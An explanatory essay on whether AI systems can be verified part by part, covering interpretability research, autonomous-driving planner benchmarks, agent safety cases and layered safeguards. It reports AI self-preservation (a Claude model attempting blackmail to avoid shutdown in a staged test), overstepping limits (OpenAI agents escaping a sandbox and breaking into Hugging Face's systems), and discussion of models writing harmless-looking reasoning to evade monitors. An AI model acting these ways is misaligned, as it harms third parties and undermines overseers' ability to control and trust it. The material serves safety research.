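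Repeated runs of the same search often find different parts in a network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, only 30% of 131,000 features from the language model Llama 3 8B appeared in both runs. Some types of autoencoder were more consistent. Two different lists of features may both describe the same activity fairly, but engineers need to know that a part exists independently of the search that found it before they assign it a requirement.

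### Comparison with simpler methods

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether features help with a practical task, detecting users who want help with something harmful. Using a 9-billion-parameter version of the model Gemma 2, they trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test prompts used jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals) that were missing from the training set.

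The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. It scored above 0.999 on the new prompts. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them, but scored distinctly lower than the probe on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activations also scored up to 0.048 lower on the new prompts, so the copy had lost relevant information.

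The features did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training the probe, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to the autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also detect such flaws.

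The DeepMind team gave autoencoder research a lower priority but did not call the method useless. Earlier tests had found that simple methods beat autoencoders at steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its answers. But *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that autoencoders come close to a standard fine-tuning method when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features.

The probe's success is modest evidence for separability, since it means one direction in the model's activations carries information about harmful intent. Engineers can use such a probe as a monitor that needs little compute, but they still would not know which parts of the network produce or use that information.

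### Circuits that serve several tasks

Some circuits also work outside the task on which researchers found them. Earlier researchers had found a circuit in a small version of GPT-2 that supplies the missing name in sentences such as "Ana and Tom had lunch, and Tom passed the salt to". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, reports the same circuit in a larger version of GPT-2. When that model names the colour of an object in a list, about 78% of the attention heads involved are the same.

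The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four attention heads to behave as they did in the name task, the score rose to 93.7%. This is an excellent example of debugging, because they used knowledge of one circuit to find and repair a fault in another.

However, this sharing makes verification harder. A spacecraft part can also serve two functions, but its designers record a requirement for each. A developer who retrained the shared heads to improve answers about colours could damage answers about names, and would have had no warning of this before the researchers compared the two circuits.

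### The shared workspace

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a more general kind of sharing in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They searched Anthropic's Claude models for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which the brain's specialised processes share information through a common workspace.

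For a layer whose activity is h, they calculated how a small change in h alters the activity of the final layer, and averaged the answer over positions in 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying h by J and then applying the model's last step for choosing words gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones the layer's activity tends to make the model write, now or later. Each word also has a direction in the layer's activity, and the workspace consists of combinations of a small number of these directions.

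The workspace has about 25 active directions at a time, which together account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. It appears only in the middle layers, from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether models use the workspace by swapping one concept in it for another. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the workspace although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

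They also split the representation of each middle step into a portion inside the workspace and a much larger remainder outside it. Changing the inside portion redirected the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Changing the remainder did so in 28%, or 6% when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the workspace. Most of the effect on the answer therefore came from a small, identifiable set of directions.

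Other abilities hardly depended on the workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while the model read a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the most active workspace directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge tests or judgements of whether a text was positive or negative.

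Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the main findings of Anthropic's global workspace paper on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he compares a consistent direction for each concept to well-organised software, in which separate modules communicate through clear interfaces. If many circuits read and write "basketball" in the same place, each can use the result regardless of which circuit produced it.

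The workspace may help separation, because a common format would give engineers a place to inspect what passes between circuits, somewhat like Mobileye's sensing state. Gurnee and colleagues tested for a common format by making the same exchange for questions that need different operations. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The exchange gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the workspace to begin with.

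A shared workspace also creates connections. If ten circuits write to it and ten others read from it, there are 100 routes by which one circuit can affect another, and a faulty entry can cause errors in all ten readers at once. Units on a spacecraft may similarly share a data line, but engineers specify what each unit may send on it, and nobody wrote such rules for Claude.

The workspace is not physically separate either. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache stress that the workspace's directions run through the same units that carry everything else, whereas their own theory predicts dedicated neurons in the brain. So an engineer could not isolate the workspace by choosing a set of neurons and freezing them.

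A more serious problem for verification is that information can bypass the workspace. The model continued in Spanish by some other route, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the processing outside the workspace is divided into clearly separate modules. They warn that, with enough training, a harmful habit could become automatic and no longer appear in the workspace. Their method also detects only concepts that correspond to a single word or part of a word, and Nanda expects it to miss things and raise false alarms.

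On balance, the workspace makes networks easier to inspect but harder to verify part by part, and one experiment with Sonnet 4.5 shows both effects. In a staged scenario, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it did so in none of 180 runs. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the workspace. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model's written reasoning called the scenario a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This finding would be useful to an auditor, but changing the model's recognition of tests also changed its conduct in a dangerous situation, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the link.

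### How much separation verification needs

Debugging and verification need very different amounts of separation. If a partial account of a network lets engineers trace seven faults in ten, they save a lot of work and can look for the other three in some other way. In a safety case, the unexplained remainder limits what engineers can claim. As long as the requirements on the parts are sufficient for the whole,

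P(system fails) ≤ P(some part breaks its requirement) + P(an undeclared influence changes the result)

Suppose the parts break their requirements once in a million demands, and undeclared influences change the result once in 1,000. The bound on the failure rate is then about one in 1,000, and improving the parts barely lowers it. To support a claim of one in a million, engineers would have to show that undeclared influences almost never change the result.

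Elhage and colleagues give an example of a statement that would help: "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". This claim covers every such feature, so an incomplete list of these features cannot support it.

A convincing demonstration would use a model of commercial size and a requirement chosen by someone other than the method's inventors. Researchers would name the part responsible and declare its interface before any testing. Independent searches from different random starts would have to find the same part. Researchers would then set the rest of the network to the most damaging values within the range that occurs in use. The part would have to keep meeting its requirement as long as its declared inputs stayed within limits.

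As a last step, researchers would test whether changes stay local by retraining the rest of the model on many narrow tasks, including some like Betley's, and checking whether the part's old test results still held. If the part stayed within its limits after each of 300 different retrainings, engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar retrainings would push it outside them. A much stronger claim would need a proof about the weights, like those Gross and colleagues wrote for their small networks.

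The evidence from ordinary networks falls far short of showing separable parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched longer for damaging deletions in their four-layer model, they kept finding deletions that did more damage. The modules that Roland and colleagues trained for restricted subjects come closer to being separable, because the developers fixed their boundaries in advance. When a module is switched on, however, its output is added to the core's, and the next layer receives only the sum.

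## What modular design costs in performance

Developers can set a system's boundaries before training, but those boundaries can make the system perform worse. An interface may discard information that the next part needs, and a team may tune its part for a score that has little to do with the final task. If these losses are large, companies will probably choose monolithic designs even where modular ones are easier to verify.

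### Information lost at an interface

Suppose a self-driving car passes a row of parked cars, and its perception module gives the planner only each vehicle's position, size and speed. One parked car in 20 is about to pull out, and only those cars have their reversing lights on. The planner gets no information about the lights, so it has to treat all parked cars alike. If slowing down adds 3 seconds and an emergency stop is as bad as a 100-second delay, the planner does best by slowing for every parked car. This adds 3 seconds per car, while never slowing would be as bad as an average delay of 0.05 × 100, or 5 seconds. A planner that also received information about the lights would slow for only one car in 20, for an average delay of 0.15 seconds per car.

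Let s(x) be the list that perception makes from an image x. Any rule for driving by s(x) is also a rule for driving by x, so

lowest possible cost using x ≤ lowest possible cost using s(x)

This compares the best possible planners, but developers only have the planners they manage to train. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's 2016 result suggests that a network working from the whole image may need far more examples. Designers can also add the lights to the list, if they think of it.

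*GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a planner gains by looking at the image again after condensing it. The planner reduces the views from four cameras to a coarse summary, proposes 64 paths and picks the one it rates highest. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans in recorded traffic from 0 to 100, it scored 88.2 with the summary alone and 94.2 when it could look again, in full detail, at the parts of the image along each path. Looking again at the whole image gave only 90.2, and random parts gave 83.2, so the relevance of what the planner saw again mattered more than the amount.

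The same step added 0.7 points to one planner with a different summary and 2.0 to another. Planners using a coarse summary therefore lost between 0.7 and 6 points, depending on how good the summary was. These summaries were learned numbers, so the experiment does not show how many points a planner would lose by using a readable list.

### Parts tuned for their own scores

Suppose 1,000 vehicles come into view during a test, and 10 of them are in the car's path. Detector A finds 950 vehicles, including all 10. Detector B finds 980 but misses two of the 10. A perception team judged on the number of vehicles found would choose B, and the car would be more likely to crash. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that perception modules may be optimised for detection scores only weakly related to planning. In requirements flow-down terms, the perception team received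 the wrong requirement. Training perception and planning together would favour a detector like A, as would a detection score that gave more weight to vehicles in the path.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that a planner can get better at forecasting a human driver's path while getting worse at driving. They scored forecasts over the next eight seconds, and scored driving in a closed-loop simulation, where the car follows the planner's decisions and earlier mistakes affect what happens next. Cutting the maximum acceleration of a simple rule-based planner to a tenth of its original value raised its forecasting score from 38 to 48 and lowered its driving score from 77 to 54. A small network given only the car's recent motion and the centerline of its lane had the highest forecasting score, 86, but also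 scored 54 for driving.

End-to-end training alone does not remove this problem. Developers often train end-to-end networks to imitate human drivers, a task close to forecasting, so these networks can also be tuned for the wrong score.

### The 2023 planning result

Dauner and colleagues ran these tests on nuPlan, a simulator that uses 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, follows the middle of the lane. It combines five target speeds with three sideways positions to make 15 proposals, simulates each for four seconds, and picks the one that scores best on safety, progress and comfort. If the chosen proposal would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard.

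PDM-Closed scored 92 when the simulated traffic reacted to the car and 93 when it did not. The best learned planner scored 72 and 73, below the 77 and 76 of a simple car-following rule more than twenty years old. A version of PDM-Closed with an added learned module won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. The module changed only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car never followed, so it improved the forecasts without affecting the driving.

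The result is weaker evidence for modular cars than it may seem. Every planner, learned or not, received the true positions of other road users and a detailed map. The test therefore compared rule-based and learned planning with perfect perception, and did not measure the effect of information a real perception module would lose. PDM-Closed also could not change lanes, and its scoring formula closely resembled the benchmark's.

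Learned planners have since caught up, often with help from rules. In reactive traffic on the same benchmark, the learned Diffusion Planner scores 82.8 alone and 92.9 with rules refining its output. *CaRL* (2025) reports 93.1 for a purely learned planner, although a later comparison lists it at 90.6, below PDM-Closed's 92.1. *nuPlan-R* (2025) found that rule-based and hybrid planners lost points when the surrounding traffic behaved more realistically, so part of their lead came from the simple simulation.

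### Results from camera images

On newer benchmarks, planners have to work from camera images. UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023, appears in many of the comparisons. Its modules for tracking vehicles, mapping the road and forecasting movement produce outputs that people can read, but its learned planner takes the modules' internal numbers as input.

| Benchmark, scored out of 100 | Hand-written planner | UniAD | A leading learned planner |
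|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 89.1 (PDM-Closed, with true positions) | 83.4 | 94.5 (CLOVER) |
| HUGSIM | 41.8 (reading UniAD's perception) | 32.0 | 44.9 (WA-JEPA) |
| Bench2Drive | No result | 45.8 | 72.2 (GGDriver) |

*CLOVER* (2026) presents the leading system on NAVSIM, where human drivers score 94.8. GGDriver is close behind with 94.2, although its developers gave it no labels for vehicles or lanes. But they trained it to rank paths with the benchmark's own scoring program, so part of its high score may come from preparing for this test.

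None of these results is for a complete modular car with separately trained perception. The HUGSIM row comes closest to a controlled experiment. Look (2026, *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*) kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its planner with each of sixteen hand-written ones in turn. These planners used UniAD's detected vehicles, forecasts and road outlines to drive through 436 simulated scenarios based on recordings of real streets. Nine of the sixteen beat UniAD's own planner and seven did worse. The best gained 9.7 points, with a standard error of 1.4. Picking the best of sixteen slightly overstates the gain, but the runner-up gained 9.0.

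The gain was largest with cars that stood still or came towards the test car. UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the best hand-written planner hit it in 13. Neither did well against cars that steered at them, because UniAD's forecasts did not predict the swerve. The hand-written planner left its route more often at turns, where UniAD's road outline often missed the branch it needed. The planner had no camera image in which to look for the missing road, so this is another case of information lost at an interface.

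The readable interface also helped Look identify which part was at fault. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the hand-written planner finished the route with the same perception, so UniAD's planner had caused the crash. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look could not tell which part was responsible.

UniAD may be an easy planner to beat. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that the software that runs Bench2Drive often replaces a model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. When they stopped this on a set of ten routes, UniAD's score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while the score of another model, VAD, barely changed. A car that ignored its cameras and drove along the route at a constant 18 km/h scored 48.6. They also found that UniAD's planner made little use of its perception output. Look's experiment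 is therefore good evidence that a readable interface can support better driving than a weak learned planner, but it doesn't show how much performance a strong learned planner would lose if confined to that interface.

### What the benchmarks leave out

In NAVSIM, the planner produces one plan and cannot revise it. HUGSIM adds cars but no extra pedestrians or cyclists, and it does not penalize driving in the oncoming lane. Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still; the two had a correlation of 0.97 across eight models.

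The tests are also far too short to measure rare failures. The 1,118 nuPlan scenarios that Dauner and colleagues used last 15 seconds each, or about 4.7 hours in total, while Mobileye discusses a target of one failure in ten million hours. A design that scores three points lower on a benchmark might have these rare failures more often or less often than its rival. The scores also leave out the effort of showing that a car is safe, and reducing that effort is the main reason to accept a modular design.

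### Designs that mix both approaches

In GM's and Waymo's designs, components produce readable outputs but also pass each other numbers that people can't interpret. This limits what is lost between components but makes the planner harder to verify. GM says that purely modular systems adapt less well to new places and rare situations, but it has not published measurements of this.

*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), by much the same group that examined Bench2Drive, proposes a more readable planner. The planner attaches to a jointly trained model and predicts a path by imitating human driving. It then gives each possible speed separate safety scores for collisions, red lights and stop signs. The car may use only speeds that pass on all three, and brakes if none do.

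The group trained the stopping score for each speed v using the braking needed to stop within the distance d to the line, which is v²/(2d). At 10 metres per second and 20 metres from the line, this is a gentle 2.5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it is 10, about the limit of a car's tyres on a dry road, so that speed should score close to zero. After a crash, an engineer can look up which score was wrong. But the scores are still a network's estimates, because the car does not calculate the formula while driving.

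This planner raised UniAD's score on Bench2Drive by 28.5 points and VAD's by 32.7. If UniAD started from the 45.8 in the table, it finished at about 74, slightly above GGDriver. The planner lowered the score of TFv6, a much stronger model, by a few points. That small drop is the better estimate of how much readable scores reduce performance, since UniAD had so much room to improve.

Other developers keep the parts separate and switch between them. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a rule-based planner drives the car until all 15 of its proposals score zero, and then a learned planner takes over. This reverses the Simplex architecture, in which the simple controller takes over from the learned one. Switching to the learned planner makes sense when the rules can't handle a situation, but it gives control to the less predictable planner when the danger is greatest.

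### Tools, services and agents

For general-purpose AI, the dispute has relied more on theory than on benchmarks. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) replied to people who hoped to make AI safe by limiting it to being a tool. A tool such as Google Maps suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person, while an agent carries out its own decisions.

Branwen argues that tools lose on speed. If a person accounts for half the time that each decision takes, and the machine's half becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

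1 / (0.5 + 0.5/s)

which never reaches 2, however fast the machine becomes. People can also make the results worse. In contests between teams of humans and chess programs, humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Branwen writes, teams increasingly won by exploiting the other side's human mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its data, run experiments and use other software learns more from the same resources. GGDriver's gain from choosing where to look is a small example. His general proof is that an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The proof has the same form as the inequality for x and s(x), and the same weakness, because it compares the best possible systems. Branwen accepts that an agent needs enough data to learn in which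 cases acting does not help. He also expects regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents, but not to remove the pressure to use them.

Drexler expects general ability to come from many focused services, but he does not deny that people will build agents. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". He and Branwen disagree more about whether systems lose much ability when each has a narrow role.

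The leading products of 2026 are mostly built around one large general model, with tools and checks attached. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe how ChatGPT began in 2022 as a single model and by 2024 had added document retrieval, a code interpreter and an image generator. Those tools are bounded services like the ones Drexler proposes, and filters around a model resemble his separate critics. But the general model selects the tools and determines how their results are used, while Drexler would divide planning, criticism and action among different systems. Branwen's essay counts the use of outside software and databases among an agent's advantages, so these products fit Branwen's account better than Drexler's.

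In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. That explains the trend but doesn't show how much performance a more modular system would lose. A company might prefer one general model because it is cheaper to develop and sell, even if a set of services could do the work equally well.

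### Where the price is unknown

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse language models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary ones, which is the clearest documented penalty for structure in language models. That estimate is for making a network's internals readable, and dividing work among ordinary networks may take much less computation. In simulated driving, the best hand-written planner on HUGSIM scored about three points below the best learned model tested on the same scenarios, even though the planner relied on perception from 2023. On NAVSIM, PDM-Closed trails the leader by about five points, even though it had the advantage of true positions.

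No published test compares the real-road crashes of a complete modular car and an end-to-end car built by the same developer with the same data, sensors and computing power. Waymo's record doesn't provide this comparison because its cars use a mixed design. For general-purpose AI, nobody has compared a set of narrow services with one general model that had the same training budget. A fair comparison would also have to include the testing each design needs to reach the same level of assurance. A design that scores a few points lower on ability could still be cheaper to deploy if it needs less testing.

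## How evidence about parts combines for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose model reaches its users as one part of a product, and its developer can test many of the other parts separately. A coding agent, for example, begins each task with written instructions from its developer. It uses tools, such as a file search and a program that runs code, and a permission system limits which files and websites those tools can reach. An input classifier, usually a smaller trained model, screens requests before they reach the main model, and an output classifier screens the answers. A monitor tracks the agent's work and can alert a person. A safety case for the product has to combine evidence about all of these parts, including the monolithic model.

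### A claim tree for an office agent

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context of use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents such cases as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, or to deploy to certain users or for certain tasks. The users and tasks determine which harms the argument has to cover.

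Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its software, and the agent can also open customer records. The top claim is that the agent leaks records outside the company in fewer than one task in a million. For a leak to happen, the agent has to try to send records out, the network rules have to let them through, and the monitor has to fail to stop the transfer in time:

P(leak) = P(agent tries) × P(rules fail, given that it tries) × P(monitor fails, given both)

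The company can divide the one in a million among the three factors.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | What could make the evidence misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It tries to send records out in fewer than 1 task in 1,000 | 4,093 realistic tasks without an attempt | Real tasks differ from the test tasks, or the model recognises the tests |
| Network rules | They let through fewer than 1 attempt in 100 | Inspection of the settings, and 408 staged attempts that the rules blocked | Somebody changes a setting, or there is a route that nobody tested |
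| Monitor | It misses fewer than 1 in 10 of the attempts that get past the rules | 39 staged leaks that it stopped in time | Real leaks are harder to spot than staged ones |

These trials, about 4,500 in total, give 95% confidence in all three claims at once. Testing the top claim directly would take about three million tasks without a leak. Mobileye's modular proof reduces testing in the same way, and it also depends on an assumption that the tests do not check.

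This calculation assumes that each rate measured on staged cases also holds for the real cases that reach that branch. In use, the monitor checks only attempts that have already got past the network rules. Attempts unusual enough to do that may also be unusual enough to escape the monitor half the time, in which case the company should expect five leaks per million tasks. The trials would not reveal this if the testers had switched off the network rules to stage leaks for the monitor.

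The assumption is harder to defend for agents that work for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that such a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If an agent made 50 different attempts in one task, and the rules had an independent 99% chance of blocking each, at least one would get through 39% of the time. Fifty attempts would also be easier to notice than one, as long as the monitor looked at the whole task rather than each action separately. OpenAI added such monitoring after a long-running model in limited internal use failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

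The tree also needs a claim that these are the only ways to leak records. For example, an employee might paste part of the agent's answer into an email, which the agent's network rules would not prevent.

### One model, two scores

Developers publish many test results, but each result describes a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its task, stores information between steps, and passes on its actions. The model branch may therefore be harder to fill than it seems.

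ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to keep and can later rely only on those visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot see, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

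| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two reported scores came from different effort settings. At equal settings and with the same model weights, changing the harness added 36 to 80 points. Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the other.

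ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models under one minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports confused the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison. OpenAI had already published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes how Sol improved when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed its conversations.

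This matters most for claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. A tester who used the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that reaches 98% with different software around it. Such a claim therefore covers only the harnesses testers tried, and a developer who later gives the model a better memory has to test it again. The last condition for decomposition, that changes stay local, fails here even without retraining.

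Tests of behaviour also depend on what surrounds the model. After an incident in July 2026, described below, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. But Sol ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so the 48% is a rate for the model alone, not for the product. Astra's 0% is encouraging, but by the 3/n rule, even 100 trials without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

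### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In the July incident, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI described three "reinforcing" safeguards: monitoring to detect worrying behaviour, alignment to make harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, and security measures to limit what the model can reach.

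On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wants developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It calls full safety cases a "north star" for these documents but admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

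The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the safeguards OpenAI recommends, with alignment training as the first line of defence. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, have both AI agents and people check the training data, and track how often the model recognises a test, with limits that block progress. For containment, they should attack the sandbox with versions of the model saved during training, test every service the model could touch, and keep records that nobody can alter. For monitoring, they should run a live system that catches nearly all misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and pauses the run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

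Safeguards described as "reinforcing" support one another, but they may not fail independently. Some of the guidelines treat them as linked. For example, OpenAI wants to hide a model's written reasoning from the programs that grade its work. If the grades depended on the reasoning, the model could learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, which would make the monitors that read it less useful. A mistake in alignment training could therefore also weaken monitoring.

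In November OpenAI extended its account to finished models in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It writes that if one layer of protection fails, "others help prevent harm, limit consequences, or alert us so we can intervene". OpenAI again claims that the layers help but does not claim that they fail independently. It says it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, because it is less certain of the model's alignment then. As the model gains wider access, alignment and system-wide controls become more important. The case for a public product therefore depends more on the model itself, the branch that engineers find hardest to verify.

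In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the September proposal a good list that would put the industry far ahead of where it is, but he doesn't think following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about arguments that work by listing risks, and he would count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. Counting blocked attempts would help with a claim tree because they show how often the model tries to misbehave. A company that records only successful escapes learns very little about that first branch.

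### Techniques that fail under the same conditions

Developers also combine several techniques within the model branch. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether these techniques tend to fail together. If they do, combining them adds much less protection than their separate failure rates suggest. The same problem arises when a guard shares the weaknesses of the component it monitors.

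Dung and Mai compare seven techniques under seven conditions. Five of the techniques are the easiest to relate to current models:

- Human feedback trains a model towards the answers that people rate highly.
- AI feedback uses another model as the rater, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner.
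- Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them.

The next table gives their judgement of whether each technique may fail under each condition.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
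| Ability becomes extreme or rises in jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow training causes emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

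Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven conditions and are the cheapest to add to current models. The other two techniques in the study, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, avoid more of the conditions but cost much more. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person repeatedly splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs.

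Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. According to their table, however, the two methods still share the problem of behaviour that doesn't carry over to new situations. They know of no demonstration yet that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Its entries are judgements rather than measurements, and a shared failure condition does not give the probability that two techniques fail together. For example, human feedback and AI feedback might both be vulnerable to a model that fakes good behaviour and still fail on different occasions. The results also apply only to the model branch, since the analysis leaves out monitoring and safety tests. Dung and Mai regard these as promising additions because they work so differently. A developer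 who has used three training techniques on one model cannot multiply their failure rates, because all three adjusted the same weights and a test of the finished model measures their combined effect.

### Checks inside and outside the model

Bloomfield and Rushby find a similar dependence between a general-purpose model and the protections trained into it. Those protections rely on the same interpretation of a request as the answer does, so an error in that interpretation affects both. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that these protections may help, but write that "the benefit cannot be assured". They prefer checks outside the model that have their own way of interpreting the situation, though they rate even these as weakly assured.

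Their reason is that the right decision often depends on facts the guard doesn't have. When someone asks a chatbot to rewrite a text, the guard may not know whether the chatbot is helping a non-native speaker or a plagiarist. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend that developers of general-purpose models provide connection points where companies building a particular application can attach their own guards. The imaginary office agent benefits from this because its owner knows what the agent is for and which records it must not send out. A developer who releases a bare model for any purpose doesn't have this information to start a claim tree from.

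They also see no feasible way to confirm that two safeguards fail independently, and no strong reason to expect it, because some situations are hard for every safeguard. However, engineers can support modest confidence in independence and look for signs that it is missing.

### Why correlated layers still reduce risk

Even when safeguards' failures are correlated, there is still a case for adding more layers. If a safeguard only blocks actions and does not weaken the others, adding it cannot make a leak more likely. A monitor that catches half of what gets past the network rules halves the number of leaks, even if its failures are strongly correlated with theirs. A company that waited for proof that the two fail independently before using the monitor would have twice as many leaks in the meantime.

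Weak claims about dependent layers also take few tests to support. To be 95% confident that the monitor stops at least half of the attempts that get past the rules, testers need to see it stop five in a row, since 0.5⁵ is about 0.03. To show that it stops at least nine in ten, they would need to see it stop 29 in a row. Suppose the company claims only one half for the monitor and makes up the difference with the network rules, which its engineers understand best. The rules would then have to let through fewer than one attempt in 500. Showing this takes about 2,000 staged attempts instead of 408, and the tree again supports one leak in a million.

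Nuclear power stations use a similar arrangement, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as a ladder. One system runs the plant, another steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down. Engineers base the safety claim on the shutdown system. The limiting system almost certainly reduces how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown, which is disruptive and expensive. Engineers can benefit from the limiting system without proving that its failures are independent.

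OpenAI has some evidence that its own layers help. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its improved monitors. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, a model in training reached the internet because of a mistake in the network settings. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

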